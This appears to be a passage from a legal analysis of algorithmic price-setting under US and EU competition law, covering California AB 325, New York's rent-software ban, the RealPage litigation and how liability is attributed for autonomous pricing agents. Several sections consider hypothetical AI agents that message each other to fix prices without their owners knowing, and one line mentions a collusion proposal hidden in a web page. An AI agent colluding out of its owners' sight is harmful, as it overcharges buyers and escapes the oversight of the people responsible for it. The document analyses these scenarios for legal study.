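Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising, attempting to monopolise and conspiring to monopolise. It covers independent conduct, but only when that conduct threatens actual monopolisation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) calls this a stricter standard than restraint of trade. Courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market, and they have generally refused to add up the shares of firms that have not conspired. American law thus has no real counterpart to Europe's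 doctrine of collective dominance.

Under Section 2, even a true monopolist may charge what it likes, as long as it did not win or keep its position by shutting out rivals. The two sellers in the duopoly example each have half the market and exclude nobody. In its Section 2 claim against RealPage, the Justice Department alleged that the company dominated the market for rent-setting software. It did not treat the landlords as joint monopolists.

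Section 2 might apply to two rivals when one proposes that both raise prices, as happened in one unusual case. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the president of Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise their fares by 20 per cent. Braniff's president refused and had recorded the call. The Fifth Circuit held in 1984 that the proposal could amount to attempted monopolisation, because the two airlines would together have controlled important routes from Dallas–Fort Worth. That reasoning depends on an explicit proposal, so it would not cover agents that respond only to each other's posted prices.

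### California's AB 325

California's Assembly Bill 325 amended the state's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, effective 1 January 2026. Unlike most recent laws on pricing software, it applies to every industry. For example, a state regulator, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, alerted fuel companies to it in a letter, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

California's law covers any "common pricing algorithm", which is a methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set or "otherwise influence" a price or commercial term, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025). Commercial terms include availability, output and level of service. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that prices include pay, so the law also covers tools that employers use to set wages.

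Using or distributing such an algorithm is lawful in itself but becomes unlawful in two situations. The first is when someone does it as part of a conspiracy or other combination in restraint of trade. This adds little to existing law, since the state's attorney general and the California Chamber of Commerce, which took opposite sides on the bill, agreed that using an algorithm to fix prices was already illegal. The second is when someone who uses or distributes the algorithm coerces another person to adopt the price or term it recommends. A plaintiff who proves coercion does not also have to prove a conspiracy among competing sellers.

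AB 325 does not define coercion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as imposing negative consequences for refusing a price, such as a financial penalty, a lost benefit or a lower place in search results. The rule has roots in older law, since California courts had already treated a supplier that forces terms on its dealers as forming an unlawful combination with them. Opponents of the bill told the committee that they knew of no case in which an algorithm's developer had forced anyone to accept its prices. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* reports that conference speakers suggested features that automatically accept recommendations could count as coercive. That seems a stretch if automatic acceptance is a default that clients can freely switch off, but more plausible if the vendor penalises clients who do so.

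California's AB 325 applies even when the competitor data is public. Opponents had complained that the boundary was unclear in a draft limited to "nonpublic competitor data", and the enacted definition refers simply to competitor data. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for legislators voting on the final text, confirms that the law covers both kinds, on the grounds that even public data can enable collusion when competitors process it in the same way. Paula Blizzard, the state's senior antitrust official, takes the same view, according to Cooley. Many courts, by contrast, have looked for pooled confidential data.

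But using public data does not make separate agents a common algorithm. According to the California Assembly's analysis, firms that develop or use their own proprietary tools remain unaffected. The drafting history supports this. In June 2025 the bill defined a common pricing algorithm as a process that uses the same or substantially similar data and performs a substantially similar function. Opponents objected that this would cover completely distinct programs, since most pricing tools learn from similar data. Legislators removed that wording before the bill passed, along with a provision that would have made a user liable if it should have known that it was adhering to a price-fixing scheme.

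AB 325 therefore does not reach two firms that each run their own agent on public prices. It also does not reach them if they separately license the same language model. They would then be using the same software with competitor data, which appears to satisfy the definition, but neither firm would have conspired or coerced anybody.

### A lighter burden at the start of a case

AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must put in a complaint for any claim under the Cartwright Act, whether or not it involves software. The plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

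The California Assembly's analysis contrasts this with *Twombly*, which it says requires facts that rule out independent conduct. That overstates the federal rule, under which a plaintiff needs such evidence only at summary judgment. The Senate committee described the aim more precisely, as stopping California judges from adopting the federal requirement that complaints allege plus factors. California courts already read complaints generously.

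This pleading rule could matter more to two sellers with independent agents than the rules about algorithms. A buyer who alleged parallel prices and a few suspicious circumstances might get far enough to demand the agents' instructions and logs, but would still have to prove an agreement. In *Mach*, the California case about Yardi, the renters got past the pleading stage before AB 325 existed and obtained the source code, but they lost. Large class actions also often end up in federal courts, which generally apply their own pleading rules even to claims under state law.

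Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* sums up the law as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". This is close to right but understates the importance of the coercion rule. Blizzard has said the state is focusing on that rule, but California had not yet sued anyone under AB 325 when Cooley wrote, some time after April 2026. If a case succeeds, injured buyers can recover three times their losses, even if they bought through an intermediary.

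Supporters argued that shared tools let competitors coordinate without speaking, which makes price fixing hard to detect and harder to prove. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies answered that retailers use pricing algorithms to match competitors, estate agents to advise on house prices, and airlines and hotels to respond to demand. They warned that vague definitions would deter firms from using helpful software. Much of this objection does not apply to the final text, because a shop may lawfully subscribe to a tool that tracks rivals' prices as long as the shop neither conspires nor coerces. A franchisor that makes its franchisees follow a common pricing tool faces a greater risk, because this may be coercion even if the tool keeps their prices low.

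### New York's ban on rent recommendations

New York goes further than California, but only for rental housing. Section 340-b of its General Business Law took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) builds the ban on the idea of a "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it does all of the following:

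1. collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords that are not under common ownership;
2. analyses the information by computation, which includes training an algorithm on it;
3. recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

A vendor violates the act if it knowingly or recklessly facilitates an agreement among landlords not to compete, for instance by licensing software that performs a coordinating function. A landlord violates it by setting rents, "knowingly or with reckless disregard", based on such software's recommendations. Because the act treats that conduct as an unlawful agreement, renters would not need to show that one landlord had any understanding with another, which plaintiffs find the hardest part of a hub-and-spoke case to prove.

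The text does not specify what the landlord must know. The most natural reading is that the landlord must know, or recklessly ignore, that its software collects and analyses other landlords' data. The text does not require the rent to be above the competitive level, or the landlord to know that it is.

The act also does not distinguish public data from confidential data. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) separately discusses whether the act covers algorithms that use public data. A landlord could argue that a program that copies advertised rents from a website has not collected them "from" other landlords. But each landlord put those rents on the website, and legislators could have limited the act to confidential data, as other places have.

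Read literally, the landlord's rule could apply to two landlords with separate agents, because each agent would collect both landlords' rents, analyse them and produce a rent for its owner. A landlord might object that an autonomous agent sets the rent rather than "recommends" it, but a court could easily treat the agent's output as a recommendation that the landlord has accepted in advance. The act also has no exception for software that a landlord builds for itself.

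Under this rule, an agent in the duopoly example that reads the rival's price, calculates the best reply for a single round and ends at 4 would be just as unlawful as one that holds the price at 6. A spreadsheet that suggests a rent slightly below the average of the neighbours' advertised rents might also be unlawful. The objection that such laws cover harmless tools is therefore much stronger against this rule than against AB 325.

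### RealPage's constitutional challenge

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025 and asked the court to block the law while the case proceeds (RealPage, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). RealPage argues that rent recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the law's rule for landlords restricts that speech based on its content, its viewpoint and who is speaking (Patterson Belknap, *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026). The attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech. She argues that landlords who use the recommendations create a hub-and-spoke arrangement (MLex, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*, 2026).

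On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni granted a preliminary injunction against the landlord's rule. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*, she reasoned that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. A law restricting commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the restriction and the law's goals, and she found that RealPage is likely to show that this law fails. Caproni called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win on the question of protected speech.

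The ruling is provisional. New York has asked the court to reconsider and lift the injunction (Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The injunction covers only part of the act, so a vendor that knowingly helps landlords agree not to compete can still be liable. That rule requires an agreement, so it does not apply to two independent agents.

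Devlin expects the reasoning to threaten other laws that restrict pricing recommendations, whether they regulate the vendors or the businesses that follow the advice. It may threaten a law about autonomous agents less. RealPage's clients read its recommendations and decide what to do, but an agent that changes its owner's price directly gives nobody advice. The Supreme Court has treated ordinary regulation of the amount a seller charges as regulation of conduct rather than speech. A seller could still argue that the posted price is itself information for customers, but the agent's calculations look less like speech as its owner gives it more control over pricing.

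### Other state and city bans

Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting* lists earlier bans on rental software in Jersey City, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle. CRE Daily's *AI Rents Banned In New York Housing Market* identifies Connecticut as the first state with such a ban and New York as the second. Most of these laws are narrower than New York's because they apply only to software that uses confidential data.

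| Law | Market | Competitors' data covered | Must someone prove an agreement? | Would it reach separate agents that read only public prices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 325 | All | Public and non-public | Yes, unless someone coerces another to adopt the price | No |
| New York, rule for landlords | Rental housing | No distinction in the text | No | Possibly, but a court has blocked it for now |
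| New York, rule for vendors | Rental housing | No distinction in the text | Yes | No |
| Connecticut | Rental housing | Non-public | No | No |
| San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis | Rental housing | Non-public | No | No |

A ban limited to confidential data lets a landlord keep tracking advertised rents in a spreadsheet, and it targets the practice that RealPage has promised to stop. It may also survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than New York's rule, since a narrower restriction is easier to tailor to the goal of preventing collusion. But it doesn't cover agents that learn to keep prices high by watching advertised rents.

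California considered a much broader rule, Senate Bill 295. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in July 2025, the bill would have prohibited any pricing algorithm that uses competitor data or was trained on it. Taken literally, that description covers two separate agents reading posted prices. It also covers a shop's program that matches a cheaper rival's prices, which helps explain why legislators preferred AB 325.

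### The federal bill

Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight other Democrats introduced the current version of the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act on 23 January 2025, after an earlier version failed in the previous Congress. Its sponsors want to close what they call a loophole. They say the law requires proof of an agreement, which may not exist when algorithms set prices (Multifamily Dive).

Senator Klobuchar's bill would require courts to presume that competitors had agreed to fix prices if they shared non-public information through a pricing algorithm, and would ban the use of competitors' confidential data in such algorithms, according to MLex's *US Senator Klobuchar introduces algorithmic price-fixing bill* (2025). The presumption would have been most useful to plaintiffs like the Atlantic City hotel guests, who alleged pooled data but had to argue for years over whether they had alleged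 an agreement. It would not help buyers facing two agents that read only public prices, because the agents' owners share no confidential information.

The bill's transparency rules apply more widely. Companies would have to disclose that they use algorithms to set prices and respond to government audits. When Klobuchar introduced the earlier version, her office's *Klobuchar, Colleagues Introduce Antitrust Legislation to Prevent Algorithmic Price Fixing* explained that enforcers could audit an algorithm if they were concerned that it might be harming consumers. Such an audit would not depend on confidential data, so officials could examine both sellers' agents and compare their instructions. If each owner had only told its agent to maximise long-run profit, officials would find nothing the bill forbids. But if an owner had chosen a setting because it discouraged price cuts, the audit could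 provide the evidence of purpose that *Ethyl* requires for a Section 5 case.

None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows the bill with the Senate Judiciary Committee and lists no amendments. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

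## Who answers for an autonomous agent's prices?

When software chooses a price, a court has to decide whether the sellers made an unlawful agreement and who is responsible for the software's behaviour. Lawyers call the second question attribution. A seller can be responsible for its agent's conduct even if that conduct is lawful. People easily confuse the two questions because a seller that blames its software for a high price seems to be dodging responsibility.

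In the hard case, two sellers' separate agents watch posted prices and hold a price of 6. Even if a court treats everything the agents did as their owners' own acts, each owner has only watched its rival, charged 6 and stood ready to drop to 4 if the rival cut its price. Human sellers may lawfully do all of that, so buyers still have no claim for price fixing. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, note the same limit in American agency law. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for what an employee did only if it was a tort, meaning a civil wrong.

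Attribution matters when agents do something that people could not lawfully do. Suppose the two agents can also send each other messages. One offers to charge 6 as long as the other does, the other accepts, and neither owner reads the exchange. Two sales managers who wrote those messages would have fixed a price. In this "message case", the owners' liability depends on whether the agents' messages count as the owners' own.

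### The firm that deploys the agent

American law offers two ways to hold a firm liable for what its pricing agent does. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the firm itself sent any messages that its agent sent. A court could also compare the agent to an employee. Companies are liable for antitrust crimes that their employees commit in the course of their jobs, even against orders. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier as part of a local boycott, although his managers had twice told him to take no part. By the same reasoning, a firm could not escape liability just by adding "do not collude" to its agent's instructions.

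Neither route requires a court to treat software as a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, and argues that attribution achieves in practice what proposals for AI personhood are meant to achieve. A firm's instructions to its own pricing agent are also not an agreement under Section 1, because an agreement must join separate decision-makers. Glad, the Justice Department official, cites a 2010 Supreme Court decision for this requirement.

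In Europe, Article 101 applies to "undertakings", which are economic units that may include several people or companies. Employees belong to the undertaking because they work under the firm's direction, as Steptoe's *We're Not Together* explains, so their conduct is the firm's own. The European Commission takes the same view of pricing software that a firm controls.

However, *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article in the journal European Papers, argues that a court probably cannot attribute a self-learning agent's conduct to the firm that uses it, because the agent is too autonomous to be a tool and does not act under the firm's direction. The article accepts that a firm answers for software that follows a fixed strategy, because such software is a tool the firm understands.

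This conclusion is hard to accept because the firm chose the agent, set its objective, sold at its prices and kept the money. The article also concedes that software cannot itself be an undertaking, so if the conduct is not the firm's, nobody answers for it. A firm could then reduce its legal risk by choosing the agent it understood least. Courts would do better to treat an agent's unpredictability as evidence about what the firm knew.

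The article makes the opposite mistake about a simpler program, one that signals a price increase and waits to see whether rivals match it. The article argues that because a firm knows how its own program works, it may be taking part in a concerted practice even if it only receives such signals and adjusts its prices, unless it publicly distances itself. But knowing how the program works shows that the firm controls it, not that the firm has had contact with a rival. The argument is stronger for signals that customers cannot act on than for prices at which they can buy.

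### The vendor

A vendor can break European competition law without selling anything in the market where prices rise. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, served two cartels among makers of heat stabilisers, chemicals that protect plastics during processing. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015), AC-Treuhand organised regular meetings in Zurich until 2000, supplied sales data, monitored whether members kept to their agreements and offered to mediate disputes. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand in 2009, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal on 22 October 2015.

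The Court found nothing in Article 101 that limits it to firms active in the affected market. Its main reason, quoted in *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (Busscher, Herz and Vedder, 2015), was that authorities could otherwise not stop a firm from actively contributing to a restriction of competition in a market where it was not active itself. The Court also found that the services of the consultancy AC-Treuhand were directly linked to the cartels' aims and were not "mere peripheral services". According to Lexgo's *Court of Justice confirmed that cartel facilitators can be liable*, AC-Treuhand acted in full knowledge of the facts.

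Busscher and colleagues think the Court should have left this extension to legislators. They argue that AC-Treuhand wanted to sell consultancy, not to raise the price of stabilisers, and that a reader of Article 101 could hardly have foreseen that it would be liable. They also ask where facilitation begins, and whether a firm that only aggregated data or provided a meeting place would be liable. That uncertainty matters to software vendors because aggregating data is much of what some pricing tools do.

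AC-Treuhand served cartels that already existed. A vendor that pools competing clients' confidential data and monitors how often they override its prices would resemble AC-Treuhand if those clients had an understanding with each other. In the hard case, a vendor that supplies separate agents to both sellers has no infringement to facilitate, because the sellers have no agreement. American law reaches a similar result because a hub-and-spoke conspiracy requires an agreement among the competitors themselves, called the rim.

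### When a client answers for its provider

The reverse problem arises when a vendor coordinates prices and its client says it knew nothing. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a Latvian company hired outside help to bid for a public contract, and a subcontractor working on the bid was also preparing bids for two competitors without telling the company. According to the law firm Noerr, the subcontractor used the company's draft prices to set one competitor's bid 5 per cent lower and the other's a further 5 per cent below that.

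An adviser to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Wathelet, proposed presuming that the client was liable unless it could show, among other things, that the provider had exceeded its role and that the client had taken precautions. The Court refused. It held that a client answers for an independent provider's part in a concerted practice only if one of these conditions is met:

- the provider was in fact working under the client's direction or control;
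- the client knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them;
- the client could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

In *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the foreseeable-risk condition. The Court adapted it from *Anic*, in which the firm had attended meetings with the other cartel members and could judge what they might do. A client that knows nothing of its provider's activities has no basis for judging what the provider might do, so Sanchez-Graells concludes that courts can never sensibly apply the condition.

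The condition that a client foresaw the risk and accepted it is easier to apply to pricing software. If a vendor warned its clients that their agents had begun negotiating with each other, a client that left its agent running would meet the condition. But the client must have foreseen anticompetitive acts, not just high prices. Knowing about published experiments in which agents settled above the competitive price would not be enough, because lawful tacit collusion can produce the same prices.

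These conditions apply when a vendor runs the pricing service as an independent business. A seller that runs its own agent has no separate provider who could be liable instead. Many arrangements fall between these two. A provider with little autonomy is more likely to be working under its client's control. A client that writes the agent's objective, sets its price limits and can switch it off probably controls the service for this purpose.

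A client whose vendor secretly used its data has a good defence. In *VM Remonts* the Court said a company does not become liable merely because its provider, without telling it, used its confidential information in competitors' bids. For shared pricing tools, Van Bael & Bellis (2023) infer from the Commission's guidelines that a firm supplying data must at least have been able to foresee that the vendor would pass it on. A firm receiving the information must have known of the anticompetitive aim and intended to contribute. Subscribing to the same tool as a competitor does not prove such foresight, knowledge or intent.

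### The developer of a general model

A developer of a general-purpose language model is less directly involved in setting prices than a specialised vendor. The hotel, rental and travel-booking cases all concerned tools built for one industry. Glad describes how a language model could become the hub of a conspiracy, but gives no test for when its developer would be liable. The developer's liability therefore has to be decided under general rules.

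*AC-Treuhand* suggests that a European authority would need to show that the developer knew of the coordination and contributed to it in a way directly linked to its aim. Selling the same model to thousands of businesses looks peripheral to any coordination, whereas fine-tuning it for a group of competitors that wanted to stop undercutting each other would not.

Two American cases about other crimes suggest a similar line. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy they did not know about. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any lawful practice could use. The jury could infer from the quantities and sales methods that the company knew of the doctor's illegal trade and had joined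 in it. Ordinary sales of a general model are more like the sales in *Falcone*. A developer could come closer to *Direct Sales* if it learned from its own monitoring that customers' agents were agreeing on prices and then promoted the service to those customers.

Negligence would be a lower standard. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that each company in a model's supply chain should owe a duty suited to its role, whether it trains the model, fine-tunes it or offers it to users. The paper's examples are defamation and copyright. Extending the idea to prices would be difficult, because American product-liability law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. A high price would also be hard to call a defect when the developer's customer asked for profit and neither seller broke the law.

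### Whose intent counts?

A price-fixing agreement requires what the Supreme Court in *Monsanto* called a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and current software may not be conscious. In May 2026 Glad gave the Justice Department's answer, which is to look for intent in a person's choice to join and rely on a system. The department considers what the person knew and did with that knowledge, rather than who wrote the code. In its view, an executive who knowingly uses software to do something that would be unlawful to do directly has the necessary intent.

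Glad added that violating the Sherman Act is a general-intent crime. In a price-fixing case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to join the agreement, but not that the defendant knew doing so was criminal. A lawyer's approval is therefore no defence, though prosecutors may consider it when deciding whether to bring charges.

This position works well for people who use a shared tool or deploy agents to carry out a plan. It does not extend the law to the hard case, because each owner there used an agent to do something the owner could lawfully have done itself. It also does not settle the message case, because neither owner knew about the exchange and so neither decided to rely on it.

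Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards to AI programs and the people responsible for them. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a human defendant to have knowledge or purpose, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably. Ayres and Balkin argue that subjective standards mainly protect human liberty, which today's programs do not have, and that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with software.

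That last principle is persuasive in the message case. If two sales managers had exchanged the promises by letter, their companies could not have escaped liability by saying that the directors never read the letters. Judging agents by objective standards would still not make tacit collusion unlawful. A court could presume that an agent intended the price of 6, but under *Valspar*, intending a high price is not agreeing on one. The argument about liberty also does not rebut Turner's objection that courts have no sensible remedy for tacit collusion.

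The table applies existing rules about people to an owner in each of four states of mind. The results are inferences, and those for the message case are much less certain.

| The owner | If the agents exchange promises to charge 6 | If the agents only watch posted prices |
|---|---|---|
| told its agent to coordinate with the rival's | Strongest case for liability and criminal charges, especially if the rival's owner did the same | Evidence of purpose, but not of an agreement unless the owners had an understanding |
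| knows what its agent is doing and leaves it running | A court would probably find that the owner had adopted the promise | Lawful |
| ignores warnings | In the US, liable if it deliberately avoided the truth; in the EU, carelessness may be enough | Lawful |
| does not know | Criminal conviction in the US very unlikely, civil liability unsettled; an EU fine is possible if the owner was negligent | Lawful |

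"Lawful" here means lawful under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 TFEU. Without an agreement, evidence of purpose could still matter under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

American courts treat a manager who ignores warnings as knowing what they would have revealed if the manager was wilfully blind, which means believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Ordering staff to stop sending transcripts of the agents' messages may meet that test, but overlooking an alert does not. European law requires less. Solicitors Journal's *Liability for engaging in anti-competitive practices* notes that the Commission may fine firms that infringe Article 101 "intentionally or negligently".

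The rival's state of mind matters too, because an agreement needs at least two parties. Glad cites a 2023 article by Asil and Wollmann, who conclude that criminal liability is probable when an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. Their scenario involves a person on one side of the exchange, whereas the message case has software on both, so a prosecutor would have to find a knowing human decision at each firm.

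### Prison, damages and joint liability

Individuals can go to prison for price fixing, and companies can face heavy fines. Glad warned that engineers, data scientists, product managers and even compliance staff could be liable in a case about pricing software if their own conduct breaks the law. They may also become witnesses. In January 2026 the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online used-vehicle auctions. Its older leniency programme protects the first company to report a cartel, so a company that hesitates may lose that protection to another company or find that an employee has already reported the cartel.

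The theory of criminal liability for shared pricing tools remains largely untested. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* states that the Justice Department has not yet brought a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. That overlooks Topkins, the poster seller who pleaded guilty in 2015, though he used code to carry out an agreement between people. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered algorithmic pricing tools* predicts that prosecutors will struggle to prove what each user knew, since clients may not understand how a vendor uses their data or know who else subscribes. The firm also notes that the department announced criminal enforcement against employers' no-hire agreements in 2016 and then lost most of the cases it brought.

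Civil damages can be far larger than the gain from price fixing. In the duopoly example, buyers pay 2 too much on 12 units, an overcharge of 24 a round. American law triples that to 72, although the two sellers together gained only 8. Each conspirator is liable for the whole sum, including overcharges on its rival's sales. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a conspirator that pays cannot make the others contribute, so a seller that gained 4 could owe 72. If the same sellers reached the price of 6 without an agreement, they would owe nothing.

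Joint liability is especially dangerous for vendors. An American court that found a vendor to be the hub of a conspiracy could hold it liable for three times the overcharges on all its participating clients' sales, however little it earned in licence fees. By contrast, the Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €348,000 across the two cartels, out of total fines of about €173 million. It set the fines as lump sums because AC-Treuhand had no sales in the affected markets.

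### The Justice Department's compliance questions

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024) guides prosecutors when they decide whether to charge a company and what sentence to recommend. It does not have the force of law. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ Antitrust Division updates guidance regarding evaluation of corporate compliance programs* (2024) reports that the updated version also covers civil investigations. As Glad summarises the questions on AI, prosecutors should find out:

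- whether the company's risk assessment covers its use of AI and pricing software;
- whether it assesses antitrust risk when it deploys new tools;
- whether compliance staff take part in that deployment;
- what the company is doing to reduce the risks it finds.

Glad advised companies to learn which pricing tools they use, what data goes in and where the results go, and warned that "The model did it" is not compliance. Following this advice should uncover pooled confidential data, and a company that also checked its agents' outgoing messages could catch agents that coordinate prices that way. In the hard case, where agents reach high prices without an agreement, an owner could answer all of these questions well and still charge 6.

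### Agents designed to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents. They would treat an agent as a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights, and require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and break the law when the benefit seems worth the risk. They think there may be a market for henchmen if the law does not intervene.

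The proposal would help in the message case. A law-following agent would refuse to promise a price of 6, even on its owner's orders, and would reject a proposal that a competitor had hidden in a web page. Because the agent would have duties of its own, a court could find that it had done wrong, as respondeat superior requires before an employer is liable.

O'Keefe and colleagues would have agents obey central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law as a priority, but do not insist that they obey every law. They see the strongest case for this requirement in agents used by government. Price fixing is a serious crime in the United States, so the law against it arguably belongs among these priorities. But an agent would still have to decide doubtful cases, such as whether posting a price of 9 for two seconds at night is an experiment or a proposal to a rival.

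The larger limit is that an agent can obey competition law perfectly and still coordinate tacitly. In the duopoly example, a law-following agent that expected retaliation would keep its price at 6 and earn its owner 36 a round. A henchman would do the same, since a secret promise would add legal risk without adding profit. With two patient sellers, buyers would therefore lose 28 a round under either design. The designs would behave differently in a market with many sellers, where prices might stay high only if the sellers made promises to each other. The law-following agent would refuse to do so, and buyers would pay less.

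## Should coordination by independent agents be made unlawful?

Some lawyers think courts could reinterpret Section 1 to stop independent agents from coordinating on high prices. Others want a new prohibition aimed at the software, and their opponents would keep the current rule. The proposals are easiest to compare on one test case, in which each seller runs its own agent. Each agent aims at long-run profit, reads only posted prices, charges 6, and drops to 4 after any seller cuts its price.

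### Can courts already reach these agents?

Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a 2026 article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, argues that the Sherman Act already forbids what these agents do. The argument has three premises:

1. Tacit collusion is a joint restraint of trade, and courts tolerate it only because a ban would do more harm than good. They cannot reliably tell it from innocent parallel pricing, and their only remedies would be to hide prices from the public or to set prices themselves.
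2. Software removes both difficulties, because an expert can test how an agent chooses its prices and a court can order the owner to change it.
3. The features that let agents coordinate are separate from the features that make them useful, so such an order would not deter useful software.

Sethi concludes that using a coordinating agent is an avoidable act from which a court may infer a tacit agreement. Courts would apply a shortened rule of reason instead of the per se rule. A plaintiff would first show by testing that an agent coordinates. The owner could then offer a justification, and the plaintiff would win by showing that a less harmful agent could deliver the same benefit.

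Critics compare pricing software to binoculars. If two petrol station owners bought binoculars to read each other's signs, no court would ban the binoculars. Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, while a pricing agent also contains a rule for reacting to that information.

The precedents are less helpful than Sethi suggests. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), a Washington estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he would raise his commission from 6 to 7 per cent and did not care what they did. Several then raised theirs. In the 1990s, airlines posted planned fare increases in a shared database, attached codes that rivals could read but customers could not, and postponed an increase until the others matched it. The Justice Department ended that practice with a settlement. In both cases, competitors received a message that was of little or no use to customers.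 An agent that posts a price of 6 sends no such message, because customers can buy at that price.

The first premise is also disputed. Sethi quotes a 2004 Third Circuit decision that gives two separate reasons for tolerating tacit collusion: it is not an "agreement" within the meaning of the Sherman Act, and courts have no remedy for it. The second reason may not apply to software that experts can inspect, but the meaning of "agreement" stays the same. Sethi treats the word as shorthand for an economic judgement about costs and benefits, but a Third Circuit judge would have to set aside *Valspar* to do the same.

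The third premise depends on how the test works. For programs with fixed rules, Sethi would have an expert read the code to see whether a seller's price depends on its rival's. Sethi's reason is that competitive sellers take the market price as given, which is true when many sellers offer identical goods. But in the duopoly example, the most competitive strategy is to charge 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price, so code that never coordinates would fail this test. Sethi elsewhere calls watching rivals in order to respond aggressively "the essence of competition". A workable test must therefore examine how an agent reacts to its rival.

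### Arguments that stop at shared tools

In a Capitol Forum essay, *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, Fisher (2026) also wants courts to revive tacit agreement as a ground for liability. Fisher argues that courts have kept raising the standard of proof because they assume that cartels are unstable. Recent economic evidence shows that cartels can last, and algorithms can make them last longer. Fisher concludes that courts should worry less about condemning innocent firms and more about letting guilty ones go.

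Part of this reasoning works against Fisher's conclusion, because a high price is weaker evidence of an agreement if software can easily sustain it. Fisher mentions agents that learn to collude on their own, but the essay's remedy is an injunction against shared pricing tools. The sellers in the test case don't share a pricing tool, so the injunction wouldn't apply to them.

Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, calls pricing software "the perfect cartel manager". To find the price that maximises joint profit, a cartel manager must know the members' costs and estimate how sales respond to price. Software can calculate both from the members' reports and update them as new data arrive. Hovenkamp considers it an exchange of information, which is often lawful, if a vendor only collects and returns market data, but a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the vendor also asks each client to commit to the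 recommended price. He thinks the Ninth Circuit wrongly decided *Gibson*, the Las Vegas hotel case. He reports that California's new law on common pricing algorithms has already been used against software that recommends petrol prices and can change them at the pump.

Hovenkamp's argument covers pooled data and common tools but not the test case, because he makes liability depend on what the human participants agreed to do.

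The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a statistical test for pricing tools that several firms share, and Sethi adopts it. As Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* explains, if firms have agreed to adopt a vendor's algorithm, its prices should rise as more of them adopt it. An expert would compare adopters' prices with the adoption rate, after allowing for costs and other influences. Brown and MacKay found that faster pricing technology can raise prices without coordination, so Sethi's belief that only coordination can produce this pattern is too strong. The test also cannot be applied to two sellers with unrelated agents, because they have no shared tool whose adoption an expert could measure.

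### Banning reward and punishment

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argued that software that chooses its own pricing rules does not violate Section 1, and proposed a way to make its collusion unlawful. Sethi borrows many of Harrington's ideas about testing but rejects this view of existing law.

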